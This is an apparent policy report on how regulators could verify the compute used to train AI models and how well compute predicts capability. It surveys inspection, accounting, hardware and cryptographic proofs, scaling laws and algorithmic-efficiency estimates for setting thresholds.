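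Chip owners could evade detection better by colluding, with each contributing a few chips to a shared run. The verifier can counter this by treating all the world's chips as if they had one owner. Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that means 232 inspectors, fewer than the roughly 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Ten million chips was over five times the world's stock in 2022, but it no longer looks like a generous assumption. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and its sales have grown rapidly since.

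### Re-running part of the training

This design works only if the verifier can recognise a false transcript. Shavit builds on proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for establishing who trained a model. The trainer saves copies of the model at intervals. The verifier picks some pairs of consecutive copies, repeats the training between them and checks that the result is close to the later copy. The verifier can't require an exact match, because small differences in how chips round and order their calculations make repeated runs diverge.

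A forger can exploit that tolerance, and later researchers have found ways to fool the original method. Shavit's task is harder because proof-of-learning was meant to stop an outsider from claiming someone else's model. Here the forger is the developer, who knows the real transcript and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the training run. Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem.

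Some forgeries are easy to block. A developer might present one long run as several short ones by claiming that each started from random weights, when it really started from the final weights of the previous run. The verifier can check the starting weights if the rules require the developer to generate them from a short seed with a public formula. The developer could also register a hash of its settings and training data before the run, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. But in reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its training data during the run, so the developer can't register all of it in advance. This gap is more serious than it was in 2023 because developers are moving more compute into reinforcement learning.

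The verifier also needs somewhere to re-run the computation, because developers won't hand their weights and data to a regulator, let alone a rival state. The usual answer is a trusted cluster, a small data centre without an outside connection. The developer controls what leaves the building, and the verifier makes sure that the machines compute correctly. Only the result comes out, ideally just "passed" or "failed". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this shared infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list building it as work still to be done.

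Partial re-running can give good statistical evidence that a declared run happened roughly as described, provided that the transcript tests are hard to fool and both sides trust the cluster. Researchers have demonstrated the basic technique, but the version that a treaty would need is still a design. Partial re-running also provides no evidence about hidden runs unless something else, such as Shavit's snapshots, forces the developer to produce a transcript for them.

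### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting starts instead from the owner's total capacity. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the owner then shows that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. This directly addresses hidden runs, at least on known chips. The verifier must know how many chips there are, be able to check the entries, and know how much work a chip should do in an hour.

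That last requirement is difficult to meet because a developer can understate its utilisation. Suppose a developer can run a job at 45% utilisation but claims 30%. The job then needs only two-thirds of the time recorded for it, and the developer can use the rest for secret training without creating a discrepancy in the register. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the register with power meters and other sensors, but they list predicting the best achievable utilisation, and the power draw that goes with it, as an unsolved problem. The estimates for the owner of 100,000 H100s above would have to be accurate to within 1% over a year to rule out a single secret run of 10^25 FLOP.

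Cloud companies already hold some of the necessary records, because they bill customers by the chip-hour and monitor power and network use. Ansari rates such monitoring as ready for use today. Software can also use this data to predict whether a job is AI training, and Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten model designs. At that rate, it would mislabel about 500 jobs in 10,000, which is acceptable if labels are used only to decide which jobs to ask about. But nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a run between several companies, none of which sees the total, and a developer with its own data centres has no cloud provider to report its usage.

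Cloud records are therefore much better at catching careless customers than developers that plan to hide something.

### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

Chips that train a large model together ordinarily have to share the corrections to every parameter at each step. For a model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 200 gigabytes. A chip that answers users' questions only has to send out text, at a few bytes per token.

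Scher and Thiergart consider this difference one of the more promising ways to tell training from use. They suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to the outside. The verifier would need to inspect the cables and monitor the site but wouldn't need to see any code. Working alone at 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a verifier who trusts the limit on the outside connection can rule out a large run within any one group.

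The limit doesn't rule out runs that combine groups, because researchers are learning to train with much less communication. Ansari notes that start-ups have already pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, but a state trying to evade a treaty might accept a good deal of inefficiency. The limit also allows a group to generate synthetic data for a model training elsewhere, because synthetic data is only text. The Commission would count the compute used to generate that data as training compute.

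The method assumes that large runs need fast connections, which becomes less true as distributed training improves. Scher and Thiergart think modest changes to existing equipment would be enough to impose the limit from outside the chips. Ansari also expects external limits on cluster size to be feasible soon, but rates limits inside the chips as speculative. Ansari finds no quantitative study of what bandwidth would stop frontier training without affecting other work.

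### Receipts signed by hardware

If chips could count their own operations in a way the verifier could trust, most of the investigation described above would be unnecessary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called a FlexHEG, which puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that sees everything entering or leaving the chip. This "guarantee processor" would sign statements about the chip's work. Devices on different chips would combine their statements into a single claim, for example that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure.

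Petrie and colleagues say the devices could also support the claim that nobody has ever trained a model above the threshold on a particular set of them. This makes the proposal unusually attractive for a compute rule, though the claim would not cover chips without the device.

The strength of the proof depends on the enclosure. If someone opens it, a sensor is supposed to erase the secret key that signs the statements, and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be public so that rival states can examine it, and they want all parties to be able to monitor the supply chain. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

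Existing chips already offer weaker evidence of how much compute a run used. Nvidia's H100 can sign an attestation of the software it is running, and it has counters that track FLOP. But Ansari points out that the counters were built for debugging and that firmware can access them. Ansari also found that, as of April 2026, attestation on these chips did not support jobs that use several chips at once, which every frontier run does.

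The security record of such features gives little reason to trust them against a government. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies were revealed in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

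Estimates vary on how long better hardware would take. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the chip. The most relevant kind is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the verifier that a computation was correct without revealing the weights or data. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a fingerprint that prevents the developer from changing them later. It then rewrites the training step as a very long list of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The verifier checks the proof with random challenges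 that a false answer would almost certainly fail.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a model because it is long, often involves randomness, and each step depends on the ones before. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report proofs of training steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

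Even there, the proofs cover only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute because it freezes the model and trains a small add-on. According to Xia and colleagues, a data-centre chip takes two to four minutes to prove a single training step, depending on the model's size. That is about 1,000 times as long as it takes to run the step.

Proving is slow partly because AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while the proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers that can be 256 bits long. The proof must also cover every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes a total of about 2.9 terabytes of memory, which fits on one chip only because the software processes the layers one at a time. Verification can also be slow, and took 14–31% as long as proving when Xia and colleagues measured this system.

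*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs of adapter training, at 17 to 31 seconds a step. It also combines the proofs of 10,000 steps into one that a laptop can check in about 0.13 seconds. Even at 17 seconds each, proving those 10,000 steps would take about two days, and adapter training uses far less compute than pre-training.

Proofs of full training, in which every weight changes, exist only for much smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network from 2014. The paper calls proving every step impractical for large language models with current techniques, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also describes the work as at an early stage.

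Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 68 days by the earlier estimate. If proving the run took 1,000 times as long, the same chips would need about 186 years. This rough extrapolation is probably too low, because *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* estimates that restricting training to an add-on cuts the number of equations about tenfold, and training the full model would not get that saving.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a finished model's loss instead of its training compute. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds, however long training lasted. But the proof doesn't show how much compute the training used, so two models with the same loss would receive the same result even if one had taken ten times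 as many operations to train.

A proof of full training that took little compute would make a verifier nearly certain of the training steps behind a declared model, but it still couldn't show that the developer's other chips were idle.

### Chips and work that escape the checks

All of these methods have trouble with chips that nobody tracks. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features and some in places that governments might never find. Consumer graphics cards also provide compute, and although their slow connections make them poorly suited to large runs, better distributed training would make them more useful. Because of these untracked chips, no verifier can promise to detect runs below a certain size.

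Scher and Thiergart warn verifiers against ignoring small data centres, because a state that wanted to break an agreement would probably spread its training over many sites. Even one site with 5,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two months. Ten such sites working together efficiently could reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

Chips also do legitimate work that isn't training. Shavit's snapshots can be extended to chips that run finished models, since those chips hold weights too, but a climate simulation has no weights to record. Until someone finds a reliable way to tell such work from training, Shavit would exempt some chips from the logging firmware. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner lets the verifier monitor, which is a large concession for a system meant to detect cheating.

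### How much is provable today

Developers can now cryptographically prove individual steps of light fine-tuning on models far smaller than those at the frontier. They can prove full training steps only on even smaller networks. Nobody can yet prove the compute of a frontier training run this way.

A cooperative frontier developer could still offer strong evidence about a declared run. Auditors could compare the hardware count with the model count, read the cloud or power records, and re-run some segments of the training. These checks would expose most careless errors and many deliberate ones, and a company that lied would risk legal penalties. That seems good enough for a filter, where crossing the threshold leads to more testing.

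The claim that no other large run took place has much weaker support. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use, and Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation, though they can't say how well these would work against a determined state. They expect technical checks, inside and outside the chip, to remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful that generous access to data centres could make up for immature technology. That is plausible for sites the inspectors know about, but it does little to help them find others.

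A treaty that capped compute would depend on this weaker claim, that there was no hidden run, because one successful hidden run could defeat the treaty's purpose. For now, outsiders can audit a frontier developer's training compute with the developer's help. They can make the absence of a hidden run more or less likely, but they cannot prove it.

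## Checking how closely training compute tracks capability

Proof of how much compute was used to train a model helps a regulator only if models trained with more compute can generally do more. Compute predicts a model's loss (its prediction error) much better than loss predicts the model's performance on tasks.

### From compute to loss

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

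L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- L is the model's loss at the end of pre-training.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.
- A and α determine how much loss the model's limited size adds.
- B and β determine how much loss the limited training data add.

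The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, a developer gets the lowest loss for a given budget by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, that ratio fixes both numbers for any budget:

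| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.074 | 0.068 | 1.960 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 0.050 | 0.045 | 1.912 |

Ten times the compute lowers the predicted loss by only 2.4%, which raises the geometric average of the probability the model gives to the correct next token from about 14.1% to 14.8%. The drop is small mainly because most of the loss is E, which no amount of training removes. The part that training can remove falls by a third. The formula doesn't show whether that reduction makes the difference between a model that can break into a computer network and one that can't.

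Both predictions are for models far larger than any in the original fit. The standard error of E is 0.03, more than half the predicted gain from the tenfold increase, but an error in E would shift both predictions equally and so would not change that gain.

Scaling laws have made good predictions about models that researchers had not yet trained. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law to small models of particle collisions, then trained five larger ones with up to 113 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. The paper reports that the law predicted the loss of all five to within 1%.

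The formula also shows how a developer can waste compute by choosing the wrong model size. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. With the corrected constants, the formula implies that about half of Gopher's compute would have been enough to reach Gopher's loss. So even with the same technology, two models can reach the same loss with compute counts that differ by a factor of two if one of them is poorly sized.

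### From loss to test scores

Researchers who study scaling laws often prefer to predict loss rather than task performance. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), which compares methods of extrapolating to 20 times more compute, uses loss to avoid "the unpredictable dynamics of downstream tasks". According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the Chinchilla formula remains the basis for predicting pre-training, but task performance is still hard to predict reliably.

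The best evidence that test scores are predictable comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and predicted scores directly from compute. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested the models on 12 benchmarks. Their formula is:

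−log Q = A ÷ C^α

Here Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, the formula predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of two percentage points. The error ranged from half a point on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on grade-school mathematics problems.

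The conditions were favourable because one team trained all the models, with the same mix of data and the same ratio of tokens to parameters, and left near-chance scores out of the fit. The largest runs took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/250 of the EU threshold. Predictions are also less accurate over longer extrapolations. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that forecasts of how often models would solve a problem were useful only if the largest model in the fit was within a factor of about 100 of the target.

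Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from other researchers' data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) showed smooth and predictable improvement as loss fell. On the rest, scores stayed flat, fluctuated, got worse or rose suddenly. Results also depended on details of the set-up. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's models improved steadily, while scores for another group's models, tested with a different number of answer choices, went up and down.

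The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues call a task predictable only if its scores follow a simple curve, so a sudden leap counts against predictability even though models with lower loss still perform better. Such a leap is tolerable for a regulator who only wants to know which models to examine. It is more of a problem for choosing the threshold, because tests on models just below the threshold might give no warning of what slightly larger ones can do.

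*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work showing that loss corresponds closely to capability across different model sizes and designs, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. Competing companies train on different data, so evidence from one company's models can't establish how closely compute tracks capability across the companies a rule would cover.

### Comparing models from many developers

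Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. A single factor, which they interpret as general capability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in test scores. Within each family with a consistent training method, this factor rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute.

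The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for general capability, allows a similar check on newer models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it and uses it to estimate a capability score for each of 179 models and a difficulty for each of 38 benchmarks. The two are scaled so that a model gets about half the marks on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The calculation doesn't use compute, so it doesn't assume any relationship between compute and capability.

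They do find one, again roughly a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Its slope is uncertain because they had enough data to measure it in only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama. Ten times the compute raised the capability score by 0.46 in Llama 2 but only 0.28 in Llama 3.1. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05.

The largest study found a weaker link between compute and capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer's identity explained about 14%, and nearly half was specific to the individual model.

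On average, ten times the compute would raise a score from 50% to 69%. Among the major developers' models, the same increase would raise a score from 50% to 75% in the half trained with less compute, but only to 61% in the half trained with more. Compute thresholds apply to large models, for which compute seems to be a weaker proxy for capability.

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. To get this figure, they took the best model from the start of the period, Llama 2 70B, and the best from the end, GPT-4.5, and divided each model's score into parts that their formula attributes to compute, the developer and other factors. The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is a website's estimate, but compute remained the main driver of frontier progress when they dropped that website's estimates. Their result is good evidence that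 record scores have depended on enormous growth in compute. Because it does not come from comparing leading models with one another, it provides little evidence about whether, of two leading models released in the same month, the one with more compute is more capable.

Their most useful result for a regulator is how much efficiency varies between models. After allowing for compute, developer and release period, the models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If the variation is symmetrical, one model in ten does as well as an average model with at least six times its compute. The true variation may be smaller, because some of the apparent difference comes from post-training that the researchers could not count. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of the same few hundred base models, and where the fine-tuning data were unknown, the researchers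 used the base model's compute.

### Hooker's counterexamples

Hooker (2024) makes the best-known case against the proxy in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She points out that Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters, and that Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

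All three comparisons use parameters, but the laws count operations. Falcon 180B trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion, so Falcon took roughly five times as much compute, not the 20 times that parameter counts suggest. Llama-3 8B still did better with less compute, which counts against the proxy, but a fivefold gap is well within the scatter that Mertens and colleagues found. The leaderboard comparison is weaker because it sets the best small model against every large one. As people submit more models, the best small one will beat more of the large ones even if the average relationship between size and capability doesn't change.

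Falcon 180B came out about seven months before Llama-3 8B, and BLOOM came out nearly two years before Aya 23. Training methods improved in between, so Hooker's pairs are evidence that the relationship between compute and capability drifts over time, which Heim and Koessler also accept. The pairs don't show that compute is a poor guide to which of this year's models deserve attention.

Her other argument is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. The count by Lourie and colleagues, a year later, largely supports her. Ruan and colleagues partly answer her by showing that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from fairly weak models. But they made those predictions from the models' scores on other tests, so a regulator who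 has only a compute figure can't make them before training.

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds as currently implemented are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She also notes that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more private data, and that these problems appear far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. That is a fair objection to treating the threshold as a line between safe and unsafe models.

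### How rough a correlation a filter can tolerate

Heim and Koessler agree with much of this and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They reply to Hooker that a crude measure is acceptable if little depends on it. US environmental regulators, for example, begin an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigate thoroughly only if it does. The EU's rule also allows a developer whose model crosses the threshold to argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

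This answers the worry about harmless models above the threshold, since a mistake there means some unnecessary testing. It is less convincing about dangerous models below the threshold, because the regulator may never look at them. Their number depends on the scatter and on where the threshold is. Suppose an average model acquires some worrying skill at 10^26 FLOP, and efficiency varies as much as Mertens and colleagues found. About half of the models just under a threshold of 10^26 would have the skill, compared with about 6% of those just under a threshold of 10^25.

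So Heim and Koessler are right that a filter can work with a rough correlation, provided that regulators leave a wide margin below the level that worries them. The margin has to be widest for specialised skills, and the skills that regulators fear, such as hacking, are specialised. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better at programming than expected from its general score. A developer that concentrates on one skill can get far more of it than expected from the compute.

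### Narrow models that are risky at low compute

All these studies correlate compute with general ability. Some models could be dangerous without having any general ability. A tool that designs proteins can't write an essay and would fail MMLU, but it might still help someone make a toxin.

Heim and Koessler distinguish two kinds of biological model. Tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, perform one narrow task. Others, such as ESM3, are language models trained on biological sequences and have many uses. Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold might make sense for the language models, but research on how either kind improves with compute was scarce when they wrote in 2024. The defunct US executive order set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general limit. By July 2024, analysts estimated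 that one model had crossed it.

The particle-physics result shows that loss can follow a scaling law in a specialised scientific field. The same may be true in biology, but that wouldn't make a general compute threshold workable. The largest model in the physics study took 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP to train, about 30,000 times less than the EU threshold. A limit low enough to include models of that size would cover many university laboratories. Lower loss on protein sequences also doesn't necessarily mean a greater ability to cause harm. For narrow models, regulators would do better to consider the model's purpose and training data.

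### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The most awkward recent case for the proxy is GPT-5, which OpenAI released about six months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5. Yet Ho and colleagues give GPT-5, at its "high" reasoning setting, a capability score of 2.65, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5.

At the average slope for the three Llama families, a gain of that size would require about 28 times as much compute. Algorithmic progress would account for a factor of only two or three in six months, according to Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Much of the rest probably comes from reasoning training and from the extra computation GPT-5 uses to answer each question. In the analysis by Mertens and colleagues, GPT-4.5 also scored well below what its estimated compute, developer and release date would predict.

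The pair is a minor problem for the EU's filter, because both models very likely exceeded 10^25 FLOP and would therefore have faced scrutiny. It is a much bigger problem for a ceiling, because a treaty that set its limit between the two models' training compute would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

Developers of closed models rarely publish the number of parameters or training tokens. Mertens and colleagues knew of only one source of these figures for the large proprietary models, which gave estimates. They also left out reasoning models, the type that now leads, because they had no data on the compute those models use to reason. Unless developers disclose their counts, outsiders can test the correlation well on open models, but only roughly on the closed frontier models that compute rules mainly target. A regulator that receives the counts in confidence could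 test it much better on those closed models.

### How to check the proxy

A regulator with access to the counts could repeat the following check every six months.

1. Collect all the general-purpose models released in the past six months, including many far below the threshold. Enter each base model only once, and count compute in the same way for all of them. Analyse models that learned from a stronger model's outputs separately, because their own count leaves out the stronger model's training.
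2. Give each model a general capability score, using a method like that of Ho and colleagues, which ignores compute. Test separately for the skills that the rule is meant to catch. Allow every model the same tools and the same amount of computation per question.
3. Plot each score against the logarithm of compute, and measure both the slope of the line and the scatter around it.
4. Use the line to predict the scores of the next six months' models before testing them. Don't extrapolate to models with more than 100 times the compute of the largest one in the fit.

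Within one developer's family of models, the points should lie close to a line, with an R² above 0.9. Across developers, a 40-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles would be normal for general ability, and a nearly 200-fold gap would not be surprising for a single skill.

The check needs models with widely different amounts of compute. If the regulator looked only at ten leading models, spread evenly between 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the usual scatter would leave a correlation between compute and capability of only about 0.57. With ten models, the correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The regulator should therefore expect a weak correlation among a few frontier models even if the proxy works.

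If the line plotting capability against training compute has moved up since the last check and kept its slope, the proxy still works, but the threshold has become too lax. The proxy has failed if the line is flat, or if models that differ a thousandfold in compute show no clear difference in capability.

A filter can fail even while capability still rises with compute, if too many models under the threshold have the skills it is meant to catch. The regulator should decide in advance what rate is too high. With a tenfold margin, about 6% of the models just under the threshold would have such a skill, so a rate of 20% would mean that the margin is too small or that developers have found a way round the compute count. A ceiling has to meet a far stricter standard, because it fails if even one model below it has the forbidden capability.

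## Correcting the threshold for more efficient algorithms

To correct a threshold, a regulator needs to know how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year, where 3x means a capability needs a third of the compute it needed a year earlier. A threshold might stay useful for a few years at 3x, but at 60x it could be out of date before a new law took effect.

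### Where the gains come from

Some efficiency gains come from the architecture. The transformer, which nearly all language models now use, replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. Other gains come from the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the parameters in response to errors, or from the training recipe, such as how to divide a compute budget between parameters and text. Developers have also learned to choose better data.

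Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured many of these innovations separately by removing them from a small transformer and checking how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the full set gave a 7.9-fold improvement over an LSTM, rather than the 21.7-fold improvement predicted by multiplying the individual gains together.

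Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post, gives data a much larger role. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so a rate of 10x a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency. The author doubts that design changes could explain a gain that large, and points to the shift from raw web text to carefully filtered and synthetic data.

### How researchers estimate the rate

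The figure of 3x comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from the Chinchilla formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more as time passes:

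effective N = N × e^(n × t)

effective D = D × e^(d × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the rates of improvement. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(n + d) each year. In their preferred fit, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

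This estimate covers only pre-training and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The newsletter post's author, who also worked on the 2024 study, calls that assumption clearly false and accepts that correcting it might make the growth rate up to nine times slower. The post also gives a wider interval of 1.5x to 64x, based on updated data.

A year later, Ho and colleagues used the capability scores from their study of 179 models instead of loss. They assumed this relationship:

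C = k × ln F + b

Let k be how much extra training compute raises a model's capability score, and b the quality of its methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6x, a year. But k differs across the three Llama families used for this average. Using Llama 2's k gives 4x a year and using Llama 3.1's gives 20x, and the confidence intervals for the three families together run from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

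The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours international limits on AI training. For each of several capability levels, the author took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median rate of progress was 16x a year, and an average weighted towards the levels the author trusted most was about 60x. Rates for individual levels ranged from 2x to nearly 30,000x, which suggests that a few unusual models can dominate the result.

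The author's overall guess is 20x, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 200x. The guess in the Epoch AI post is 10x, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a lower guess of about 4x, made in 2025 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

### Catching up and moving ahead

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* distinguishes catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls, from frontier progress, which is how much more the best developers can achieve because their methods have improved. Measuring frontier progress properly would require knowing what older methods could have achieved with today's compute budgets, and nobody ran those experiments at the time.

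Catching up is probably faster because later developers know that the capability is possible, may have read how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the first model's outputs. The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed. In MIRI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one level about a week after Grok 3, the first model to do so, with perhaps a tenth of the compute, although algorithms did not become ten times more efficient in that week.

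One commenter attributed the high result to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Removing those two models lowered the weighted average from 57x to 44x but left the median at 16x, so the median is the safer figure to use.

Even the median probably includes some savings that don't come from more efficient training, because MIRI scored reasoning models at their highest effort but didn't count the compute they used to answer. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to run because its answers were longer.

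The estimated gain from better algorithms also depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress*, which is about computer vision, explains that the gain looks small for an easy target, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute. For a hard target, better algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress, because early models might never have reached it.

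The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a filter meant to catch a known dangerous skill, because a criminal group would use any shortcut available, including another model's outputs. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's author predicted that within a year some model would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. A commenter who had criticised the method, and disagreed with the author about its reliability, made a similar prediction of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a thirteenth.

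### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed to reach it then falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, the capability requires 10^26 ÷ g^t FLOP. The requirement falls to 10^25 FLOP after ln 10 ÷ ln g years. The last column of the table shows how far a regulator would have to lower a 10^25 FLOP threshold to keep it equally strict for two years.

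| Fall in required compute per year | Basis | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Equally strict threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP |

After two years, the highest and lowest corrected thresholds differ by a factor of 400. The uncertainty within a single estimate is just as much of a problem. With the 2025 range of 1x to 50x, the compute needed for the capability might fall to 10^25 FLOP in seven months, or it might never fall that far.

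The bottom row also shows why nobody should extend these rates very far. It would put the threshold at less than a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-3. Ho and colleagues (2024) found no compelling evidence that modern methods could make extremely small models perform as well as much larger ones. Their fitted trend implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they never directly observed a gain even half that size.

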